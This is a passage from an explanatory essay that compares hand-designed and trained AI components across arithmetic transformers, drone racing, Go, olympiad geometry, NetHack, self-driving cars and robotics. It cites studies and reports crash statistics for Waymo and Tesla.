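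### Ndea's short programs

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep-learning library Keras, founded Ndea with Mike Knoop in January 2025 to look for short programs instead of training ever larger networks. Chollet's ARC puzzles show why this might work. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A short program such as "fill every closed shape with yellow" can state the rule exactly, and finding it takes only a few examples.

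Finding the right program is difficult because 100 building blocks can form 10²⁰ ten-step programs. Ndea's approach is to train a network to suggest which blocks to try. If the network could narrow each step to three good candidates, only about 59,000 programs would remain. The method is still search, guided by a network, but people might be able to read the programs it finds.

Ndea published no benchmark results in its first year, so there is little to judge it by. Meanwhile, trained networks have done well on Chollet's own puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the original version in December 2024, although it used a great deal of computing power.

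### Designing only the safety check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes letting search produce the intelligence and using design to check what it does. People, probably with AI help, would write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system can affect, and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A trained network could then propose any plan, as long as it also supplied a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model. A small, well-understood program would check the proof. The scheme uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

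The guarantee is only as good as the model:

*P*(harm) ≤ *P*(harm if the model is right) + *P*(the model is wrong)

If a proof puts the first term at one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total can be as high as about 1%. A flawless proof based on Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions would still have supported approving the 737 MAX. The proposal therefore looks most useful where engineers already have good models, as they do for power grids, and least useful for an assistant that talks to people about any topic.

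Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a planned £18 million grant for a new organisation to develop the machine-learning part. Commercial AI was improving so quickly at mathematics and programming that ARIA thought it better to concentrate on tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs. Proofs about AI-written code have advanced since then, but nobody has produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system.

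### Wrong method or too little effort

None of these programmes has built a general system that competes with trained networks. Perhaps design can't produce general intelligence with a practical amount of resources, or perhaps the programmes had too few designers and relied only on humans.

These programmes had little funding. Cyc's $200 million works out at about $5 million a year, less than MIRI spent in 2020. But funding was low partly because results were poor. Investors put far more money into neural networks after AlexNet because the gain was obvious. No designed system has shown a comparable gain that would give them reason to switch back, which is close to Christiano's point about the missing track record.

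Cyc's failure is the hardest to explain by a lack of effort. At a meeting in 1983, Lenat and other leading researchers estimated that such a project would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. Cyc got about 2,000, and the project still did not reach its learning stage. The estimate may have been too low, but hiring more people would probably not have helped much, since Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total. That fits Christiano's view that design needs designers who scale with computing power. Another common explanation for the failure of rule systems, that they took too much human work to maintain, also fits this view.

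If a flawed method and a shortage of designers would both cause human designers to stall, more projects like Cyc or MIRI's would do little to show which explanation is right. A better experiment would give automated designers steadily more computing power and compare their systems with networks trained on the same budget, using tasks that weren't chosen to favour either side. The designers would have to explain how each system works, and the finished systems could not call a language model to do the hard part. If the designed systems' scores levelled off while the networks kept improving, the method would be to blame. If their scores kept rising and the explanations stayed accurate, the shortage of designers would look like the obstacle.

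If Cycorp has kept its old versions of Cyc, it could run a cheaper test by giving a public common-sense exam to the versions with one million, five million and 25 million entries. Steadily rising scores would suggest that Lenat's method worked but was too slow to carry out by hand. Flat scores would suggest that another 2,000 person-years of work would have been wasted.

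## Controlled comparisons of designed and learned parts

Cyc and the language models that overtook it had different budgets, staff and goals, so comparing them provides little evidence about design itself. Smaller experiments provide clearer evidence when researchers keep the task the same and change only whether a part of the system is designed or learned.

### The smallest network that can add

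In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then turned the exercise into a public contest, AdderBoard, which ranked trained networks separately from networks whose makers set the weights by hand. In mid-April the smallest trained network had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set one had 10.

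To qualify, a network must get at least 99% of 10,000 random additions right. It must use attention, the step in which a transformer takes a weighted average over earlier positions in the text, and write the answer one digit at a time. The program that runs the network must not help with the adding, and the same program should work for a different task if given different weights.

So the network itself has to find the two digits that belong together, add them, and pass on the carry. An AI research agent produced the smallest solution so far, which has five parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) explains how it works.

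The network reads both numbers from right to left, with a zero after each number. Each digit of the first number is therefore 11 places before its partner in the second, and the network matches them using a wave that repeats every 11 places. One attention unit averages the two digits to be added next, and the network doubles the average to get their sum. Another attention unit reads the previous column, including the answer digit the network has just written there.

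That answer digit reveals whether to carry. Let *s* be the sum of the two digits in the previous column and *o* the answer digit below them. Write *c* for the carry that came into that column and *c′* for the carry that goes out, each 0 or 1. Ordinary column addition gives *o* = *s* + *c* − 10*c′*, and therefore

*s* − *o* = 10*c′* − *c*

The difference is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it did not. The attention unit outputs a third of this difference, and the network carries when that output is above 1.5. To choose the answer digit, the network places the ten digits 36 degrees apart on a circle. It moves from 0 by one digit for each unit of the sum plus any carry, and picks the digit it reaches, so a total of 15 gives 5.

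In 58 + 67, the units digits add up to 8 + 7 = 15, and the dial stops at 5. For the tens, the network computes 15 − 5 = 10, and a third of that is above 1.5, so it carries. The sum is 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, which gives 2. For the hundreds, it computes (5 + 6) − 2 = 9, carries again, and writes 1, so the answer is 125.

This explanation covers all of the roughly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, provided the computer's rounding errors stay small, whereas the contest's test samples about 10,000 of them. The network is therefore as easy to trust as Flint's written sorting routine. In October, the agent produced the network in eight minutes for $1.05, and the network passed AdderBoard's test program without an error. The lowest undisputed count before then was ten.

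Training has also improved. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that makes no mistakes on the test. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, almost never occur in random sums, so Zarechnev made 80% of the early training examples sums with many carries, then phased these out. All three runs of a slightly larger network learned to add this way, compared with only about one run in ten under an earlier training method.

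As the trained networks shrank, people also designed more and more of their parts. Zarechnev repeatedly looked for patterns in the trained weights and built them into the network. For example, the ten digits sit on an arc of a circle, which takes three parameters instead of the 20 needed to store each digit's position separately. When one row of attention weights turned out to be almost zero, Zarechnev removed it.

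Parameter counts depend heavily on the rules. AdderBoard counts a number once even if the network uses it in several places, and it leaves out the fixed wave that marks positions. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* gives its hand-set network 95 parameters or 36, depending on whether one counts weights that merely copy a value. The maker of the nine-parameter *TinyAdder* admits to pushing the rules. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets out a stricter contest, which also counts numbers that training leaves fixed. One of Ganesan's agents cut the count to one parameter in two and a half minutes by moving the other four into the surrounding program as constants, but a stricter counter brought the total back to five.

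Even so, hand-set networks have stayed well ahead under AdderBoard's own rules. As with hidden parities, a solution can exist that training has not found. The designer of the 36-parameter network doubts that training could find it, partly because its very large output values would make training unstable. But everyone who entered the contest already knew how to add from school and only had to fit the method into a transformer. AdderBoard is therefore poor evidence that design would work for tasks like composing poetry, for which the same designer could not write out a network's weights.

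### Drone racing

Drone racing is a harder test for designers than addition because nobody has exact equations for the air around a small drone at 100 kilometres an hour. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with two designed controllers on the same track of gates.

Both designed controllers first plan a fast route and then steer the drone along it. Trajectory tracking tries to put the drone at a planned place at each planned moment. Contouring control follows the planned path but picks its own speed. The trained policy has no plan. At each step of its training in a simulator, it received the reward

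*r* = *d*₀ − *d*₁ − 0.01 |ω|

where *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the distances to the next gate before and after the step, and ω is how fast the drone is turning. It also gained 10 points for finishing and lost 10 for a crash.

The researchers used one simple mathematical model of a drone for both planning and training, then tested all three controllers on that model, in a more realistic simulator and on a real drone. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights.

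| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| A more realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| A real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when its model was roughly right but useless otherwise, because a plan that uses all of the motors' power leaves none for corrections. Engineers normally allow for this. In earlier work, they completed every flight at 6.12 seconds a lap by limiting the thrust, and averaged 5.8 seconds by having an expert tune the contouring controller at the track. These times are a fairer comparison for the trained policy's 5.35 seconds.

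Song and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning had won because it was better at optimising. They trained a policy to follow the planned trajectory, which is the designed controller's goal, and it followed the plan less closely than the designed controller did. Next they used one learning algorithm with two different goals. The policy trained to follow the plan failed in the realistic simulator, while the policy rewarded for approaching the gates flew through all of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had won because it could optimise a better objective. A drone that has drifted off course may be unable to return to the planned trajectory, but it can still head for the next gate.

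If the objective is what matters, a designed controller should benefit from it too. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) describes a designed controller that needs no planned route. Fifty times a second, it simulates 2,048 possible sequences of commands, scores each by its progress towards the gates, and averages them, giving the best ones the most weight. On a small real track, this controller took 6.56 seconds and an ordinary contouring controller took 5.84. The calculated optimum was 6.33 seconds, so it was not a true limit. A designed controller can therefore use the better objective, but in this case it was not the fastest. Zhao and colleagues did not fly a trained policy for comparison.

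Other recent work narrows the gap between the two approaches. According to *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025), contouring controllers now match the lap times of trained policies and perform more consistently in repeated real flights. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a set path, a simpler task than racing, and found that many earlier comparisons had been unfair. Researchers had usually trained the learned controller on the same task and score used in the test, but had tuned the designed one by hand. Often only the learned controller had advance information about the path. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same advantages, the two performed about equally well overall. The designed controller settled closer to the path, while the learned one recovered faster from a disturbance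 and did better when the path demanded agility.

Song's policy also outraced three human champions in 2022, but it received its almost exact position from cameras around the hall. A drone relying on its own camera must work out its position from blurred views of the gates. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won a contest in which drones had to do this, held in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It beat three human world champions in knockout races and reached 100 kilometres an hour.

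MonoRace flies a drone using two trained networks with a designed program between them. The first network picks out the gates in each image. The program estimates the drone's position from the known positions of the gates, motion sensor readings and a mathematical model of the drone. The second network, which has three layers of 64 units, sends commands directly to the motors. Crashes and repairs often shifted the camera slightly, so the team also wrote a procedure that works out the camera's new angle from recorded flights, using the gates' known size and shape.

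### Human knowledge in Go

Go has short, exact rules, and people have studied how to play it well for more than two thousand years. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared learning from human games with learning from self-play, using two networks with the same architecture. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players, while the other, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it at Go within 24 hours of training.

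A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and used some human-designed inputs. That comparison is less exact, because the two programs may not have had the same amount of training. Neither test compares design with search very directly, since gradient descent trained the networks on both sides. They show that human *examples* can limit a learner once it can produce unlimited examples of its own.

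DeepMind removed human knowledge of good moves from AlphaGo Zero but kept human knowledge of how to look ahead and build networks. These designed parts contributed much of the program's strength. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 with its tree search and 3,055 when the same network played without it. By the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 200,000. A better arrangement of layers, which Microsoft researchers had devised for recognising photographs, added more than 600 points.

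Knowledge of Go can still save a lot of training. A *ladder* is a sequence in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single stone far away can decide whether the group escapes. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first weeks, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. A short program can play out the chase to determine whether the group escapes. Ladders resemble a mild form of the parity problem, because a network that follows most of the chase correctly may still get the result wrong.

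*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes David Wu's program KataGo, whose network receives inputs that mark stones caught in ladders, groups with few free points around them, and areas that the opponent can no longer take. Wu also trained versions with one technique removed. Without the Go-specific inputs, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu also had the network predict the winning margin and who would own each point at the end of the game, in addition to who would win. Without these extra predictions, KataGo needed 1.65 times as much training. If the two effects multiply, these uses of Go knowledge together reduced the training needed by a factor of about 2.6.

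Together, Wu's changes, including several that would help in other games, cut the computation needed for training to roughly a fiftieth of what a comparable project at Facebook used. Wu needed them because he had fewer than 30 graphics processors, though a company with enough computers could do without them.

KataGo still misjudged some positions despite the extra inputs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo evaluated as safe even when it was about to be captured. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned to win the same way without a computer's help. A few lines of code can correctly count the free points around a ring of any size.

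### Extra points in olympiad geometry

In geometry, DeepMind combined a designed reasoning program with a trained network, and other researchers have since tried replacing the network. The reasoning program starts from the facts in a problem and applies fixed rules until it reaches the conclusion or finds nothing new. Another part of the program handles equations between angles and lengths.

Some proofs need a point that the problem does not mention. For example, one can prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles by marking the middle of the third side and joining it to the opposite corner. This splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, so their angles match too. The engine can complete such a proof once it has the point, but it has no rule for choosing one from the endless possibilities.

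In *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model on 100 million artificial problems to suggest points to add to a diagram. They tested the system, AlphaGeometry, on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The deduction engine alone solved 14. With human-written rules for adding points, it solved 18, and with the trained model it solved 25.

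Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, suspected that the hand-written rules were poor. Those rules added points in fixed patterns, such as a midpoint whenever two other midpoints were present. Their program, HAGeo, instead draws the figure numerically and looks for coincidences. If the midpoint of two points falls on an existing circle, for example, that midpoint is probably worth adding. HAGeo picks up to six such points at random, runs the engine, and tries again with others if the proof fails. It does this thousands of times on ordinary processors. Duan and colleagues also tried points chosen entirely at random, and built a larger set of 409 problems.

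| Source of the extra points | Solved of 30 | Solved of 409 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | not reported |
| Random choice | 25 | 204 |
| AlphaGeometry's trained model | 24 | 177 |
| HAGeo's hand-written rules | 28 | 263 |

AlphaGeometry's count is 24 here because Duan and colleagues found that one of its 25 published proofs relies on an unproven assumption that three points lie on a line.

The table does not isolate the trained model's contribution, although random points did as well as the model. AlphaGeometry used its own engine, which averaged 42.77 seconds a problem, while HAGeo's averaged 1.75 seconds, about 24 times faster. On the 409 problems, Duan and colleagues also gave AlphaGeometry a much smaller search than DeepMind had used, so that it would fit on their machine in the time allowed. The other three rows share an engine, and in those HAGeo's rules solved 59 more of the 409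 problems than random points did. In DeepMind's original test, which ran everything on DeepMind's engine, the trained model did better than the rules DeepMind had written. Nobody has published a test of AlphaGeometry's model and HAGeo's rules on the same engine with the same computing time.

DeepMind improved both the designed and learned parts of its system. AlphaGeometry2, from early 2025, has a faster engine and several larger language models, and it solves all 30 problems. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. HAGeo solved only nine of the 65 hardest problems in the larger set, even with four times as many attempts. That July, an advanced version of Google's Gemini earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad, solving the geometry problem in ordinary language without a geometry engine. HAGeo solved the same problem in under 20 seconds without a neural network.

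### Contests open to both

A researcher who builds both the designed and the learned system for a comparison may put more work into one of them. Open contests reduce this risk because advocates of each approach build their own entries, but contests have less control over other differences between the systems.

NetHack is a computer game from the 1980s in which a character explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, and a single mistake can end a game that has lasted tens of thousands of turns. The 2021 NetHack Challenge, part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, accepted programs of any kind. Hand-written programs won, led by AutoAscend, though no program came close to finishing the game. *NetHack Is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the hand-written programs' median score was more than four times that of the neural entries.

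NetHack suits hand-written rules because players have documented the game thoroughly. For example, a starving character can pray for help, but praying again too soon angers the gods. A programmer can look this up and write it down in a minute. A network that learns by playing has to pray too soon often enough to connect the bad outcome with a prayer hundreds of turns earlier.

Piterbarg and colleagues tried to close the gap by training networks on games that AutoAscend had played. Their best network more than doubled the median score of earlier networks trained on recorded games, but even larger networks and more recordings did not raise it to AutoAscend's level. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk, Bartłomiej Cupiał and colleagues doubled the best neural score for one type of character, to about 10,000 points, by keeping a network from forgetting what it had learned from AutoAscend while it trained on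 its own games. The strongest neural players therefore got much of their skill from a program that people had written.

Language models, too, play NetHack better with hand-written skills, even though their training text already covers much about the game. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) compared how 14 models played when they chose every keystroke and when they chose among 78 programmed skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. With the skills, the models got 2.9 times as far on a scale based on human games, at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of games with the skills and in 3% without them. When the researchers trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning, the models gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels with the skills as without them, for the same number of training updates.

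The models still averaged only about 2% of the scale, and no set of skills can cover everything that can happen in the dungeon. Cupiał and colleagues therefore tested a mixed version that let the model use either skills or single keystrokes. This version kept most of the benefit, and its performance generally fell less when they removed some of the skills.

Lux AI, a series of strategy contests on the data-science site Kaggle, has had less consistent results. Each program commands a team of units that gather resources and compete with another team for territory. A group called Toad Brigade won the first season, in 2021, with a network trained by reinforcement learning. A hand-written program by a contestant called ry_andy_ won the second, in 2023. In the third, which ended in early 2025, a team led by a member of Toad Brigade won with a trained network.

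The game changed each season, which may explain some of this. In the second, robots followed queues of orders and used energy whenever a player changed those orders, so careful planning helped. In the third, players could see only part of the map, and some of the game's constants changed from match to match without notice. A network can practise on thousands of such variations, while a programmer has to think of a response to each. But three seasons with different entrants are too few to establish the cause.

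### Which tasks favour which

Knowing a method for a task favours design more than knowing its rules does. People know exactly how to carry a digit, play out a ladder in Go or derive one angle from another, and in each case a written procedure was smaller, easier to obtain or more dependable than a learned one. The rules of Go fit on a page, but no one knows a formula for how promising a position looks, and learned judgement still beats anything people have written for choosing a move.

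Designed parts have an advantage when data or computing power is scarce, but the advantage can be temporary. A laboratory with more computing power could have done without KataGo's Go-specific inputs. Hand-written NetHack programs kept their lead longer, probably because rewards in that game come so late that a network learns little from extra practice. Learned parts did best where trials were easy to run, as in self-play and simulated flight. Song's policy needed only ten minutes of training on an ordinary workstation to beat the human champions.

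Training has its clearest advantage when perception is noisy, though only for the perception step. MonoRace needed a network to find gates in blurred pictures, but designed geometry could then turn the gates' corners into a position, and the same geometry would apply to gates of another size or on another track. Training also has an advantage when the model of the world is inaccurate. Trajectory tracking collapsed on a real drone for this reason, although engineers can recover part of the loss by leaving a margin or choosing a better objective.

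The effort put into each side can affect the result of a comparison as much as the task does. DeepMind's hand-written geometry rules solved 18 problems and Microsoft's solved 28, so a conclusion about design in 2024 would have applied only to one set of rules and one engine. Kunapuli and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in comparisons of drone controllers. Writing better rules takes expert time, which is usually scarcer than computing time. The five-parameter adder, the only design here that an AI agent produced, cost about a dollar, which suggests that this shortage may not last for tasks whose method is already known.

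## Cars, robots and weather forecasts in daily use

A company that puts cars on public roads can hurt people if its software fails, unlike a contest entrant who crashes a drone or loses a game, so its choice of designed and learned parts is a different kind of evidence. In 2020 Flint named self-driving cars as an exception to the success of search, because people had designed most of their software. Since then two of the best-known developers in the United States, Tesla and Alphabet's Waymo, have switched to trained networks for most of the driving.

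### How the cars choose a path

Early self-driving software consisted of many separate modules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the examples of modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognizing green lights. Programmers decided what information the modules passed to one another. For a nearby vehicle, this might be its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Anything the programmers had not thought to include was lost. Durand had a sufficient list of variables for propellers, but Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can write one for good driving.

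Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what replaced the modules. A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs a list of objects and long strings of numbers that describe the scene in a format learned during training. A slower network, built with Google's Gemini, uses camera images to handle situations that require general knowledge. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, this network can prompt the car to turn around even if the lanes are clear. Another network, the world decoder, uses both networks' outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. A validation layer then checks the path.

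During training, errors in the decoder's output pass back into the two networks that feed it, so gradient descent adjusts all three together. People chose the division into three networks and required the explicit list of objects. Engineers who know what was on the road can use that list to check whether the encoder found it, without considering where the car went next.

The validation layer checks that each path stays within limits set by physics and traffic law. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning, so it differs from the small, readable checker that Dalrymple and Skalse proposed for guaranteed safe AI. People wrote the limits, but at least some of the layer's ability to judge whether a path will break them comes from training.

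Tesla also used explicit modules until it replaced them with one network that turns camera images into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the modules had been much easier to debug, but that writing down human values was really difficult. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's view that a network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving. For instance, a driver who meets a deep puddle has to weigh driving through it against moving briefly into the oncoming lane, and few people could say exactly how much weight to give each.

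Driving systems that learn from people can pick up illegal habits. In *Article 39*, a submission for approval in Europe, Tesla argues that its network, which imitates good human driving and picks a path by weighing probabilities, is incompatible with European rules that specify what a driver-assistance system may do and when. Tesla requests five exemptions, including one that would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected to keep up with traffic. In 98% of the high-speed cases Tesla sampled, the car went no faster than the median vehicle around it. A programmer could forbid speeding in one line of code, but this network learned it from human drivers, many of whom would defend it.

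In the version that Tesla sells to car owners, the driver is the main independent check on the network, but Tesla's robotaxis have no such driver. In the owners' cars, a monitoring system detects inattention, gives increasingly urgent warnings and finally stops the car.

Understanding AI argues that Waymo and Tesla exaggerate their differences. Without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo uses "end-to-end" to mean training in which errors pass back through every stage. By that definition, Waymo's system qualifies even though it has stages. Wayve, a British company that also promotes a single network, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

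Waymo still says that the structure matters. Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president there, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. His claim carries some weight because Waymo has tried such systems, but he gave no figures. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start.

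### What the crash figures measure

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas:

1 − 0.67/3.77 ≈ 0.82

That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. The reduction differs greatly by type of crash.

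| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, which may explain the smaller gain there.

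The human crash rate comes from police reports in the same counties, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent, and that difference is large even without such an adjustment. However, the human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. It also combines all of Waymo's software versions.

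Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although its rate in Austin was higher than theirs.

The 82% comparison excludes freeway miles for both Waymo and human drivers, and freeways are where Waymo has had most trouble lately. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and paused in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps, and it resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November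 three cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

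A car can obey a rule against entering a closed lane only if its perception system has recognised from the cones, signs and lights that the lane is closed. The rule is easy to write, but people have no written method for recognising the closure. A validation layer that depends on the same perception system could approve a path into an undetected closure. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the regulator, the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for the ones in May. The regulator did not say which part of the system had failed in November.

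CBS News also lists cars that drove past stopped school buses, entered flooded streets and shut down during a power cut. Daily use reveals cases like these, which a benchmark can miss because testers can include only situations they have thought of.

Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, with its supervised system than in manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. But a person was watching the road in both groups, owners choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman dismissed similar comparisons from the company as "marketing puffery".

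Tesla's robotaxis are a cleaner test but have driven far fewer miles. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to mid-January, though robotaxi operators must report even slight contact. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the company's later figures for cars with no employee on board. They injured nobody in 3.1 million miles up to 18 October, a distance over which Tesla would have expected human drivers to cause about nine injury crashes. The count leaves out crashes in which the robotaxi did not make the first contact. Waymo's rate includes those crashes, and at that rate 3.1 million miles would produce about two injury crashes on average, with about a one in eight chance of none. So these figures can't show which company's cars are safer. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis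 Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that this may include supervised miles.

These results also don't measure how much the designed parts contribute. Waymo's 82% reflects its sensors, its maps, the staff who guide its cars remotely and the fact that its software can't drive drunk, as well as how that software is structured. Its freeway failures show that the whole system was inadequate in construction zones, but a single network might have done better or worse. Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't help much, because Tesla has no lidar, drives in different places and counts crashes differently. Waymo could measure the contribution of two designed parts by running its simulator with and without the validation layer, and then with and without the explicit list of objects. Engineers can replay the same near-collision in a simulator with only one part changed, which they can't do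 on a public road.

### Walking, grasping and the shortage of robot data

Robots that walk used to depend on equations that engineers derived by hand. A common simplification treats the robot as a weight on a light leg, kept at a constant height *h*. If the weight is at horizontal position *x*, the foot is at *p* and *g* is gravity, then

*ẍ* = (*g*/*h*)(*x* − *p*)

so the further the weight gets ahead of the foot, the faster it accelerates away. Solving the equation shows where a robot moving at speed *v* must put its foot to come to rest, which is a distance *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of the weight. At a height of 0.9 metres and a speed of one metre a second, that is about 30 centimetres. An engineer can understand the whole calculation, but it assumes light legs and firm ground that doesn't slip.

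In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich used a simulator to train a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, then ran it on the real machine. They simulated the body with standard physics, but the motors were too complicated to model well by hand, so they trained a separate network on recordings of real motors and put it in the simulator. The policy broke the robot's previous speed record by 25%. By 2022 a later version had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

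In 2024 Boston Dynamics described a controller for its commercial four-legged robot Spot that combines the older method with learning. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses settings for a designed program, which uses a model of the robot to calculate how it should move.

Getting robots to pick things up has been harder. In the designed approach, a program takes the shape of an object and looks for two places to squeeze it. The grip will hold if the line between those places is close enough to perpendicular to each surface. The largest allowed angle from the perpendicular is the one whose tangent equals the coefficient of friction, or about 27 degrees for a coefficient of 0.5. But a robot picking up unfamiliar parcels has no measurements of their shapes, weights or friction. In 2017 Jeffrey Mahler, Ken Goldberg and colleagues at Berkeley used formulas like this one to score grasps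 on computer models of objects. They then used those scores and 6.7 million artificial depth images to train a network to choose grasps from images alone.

Newer robot systems learn to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into arm movements, mostly from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Goldberg argued in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that far too little of this data exists for robots to repeat the success of language models. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 100,000 years to read the roughly 12.6 trillion words that train a large language model.

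Goldberg doubted that simulation, videos of people or human-operated robots would close the gap soon. Simulation has worked well for walking and acrobatics but much less well for hands, because the way objects slip, bend and catch is hard to reproduce. Videos show what people did but not the forces they used or their exact movements. Having people operate robots is a slow way to collect data, since eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. Goldberg proposed "good old-fashioned engineering", which means using geometry, physics and separate modules to make robots good enough that customers will buy them, and letting the robots collect data as they work. His examples were Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company he co-founded.

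Supporters of the opposing view expect more data to be enough. They can point out that experts in speech and vision also thought their hand-built knowledge was indispensable. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model partly on data from robots in about 100 homes and tested it in homes that were not in the training data. As the number of training homes grew, the model came to perform nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. Later that year another company, Generalist, reported having 270,000 hours of data on handling objects and adding 10,000 hours a week.

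Those 270,000 hours are about 31 years. Reaching 100,000 years would take nearly 1,700 years at a steady 10,000 hours a week, but about 12 years if the total doubled every year. The target is rough because an hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry contain different amounts of useful information, and because robot models usually start from networks that have already learned from text and pictures.

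Both sides want the data, but they disagree, mainly about how to get it and whether the engineered parts will still be needed afterwards. Waymo's history offers some support for each side. Waymo used engineered modules to get its cars on the road, where they gathered the data. It then replaced most of those modules with learned ones but kept the checks.

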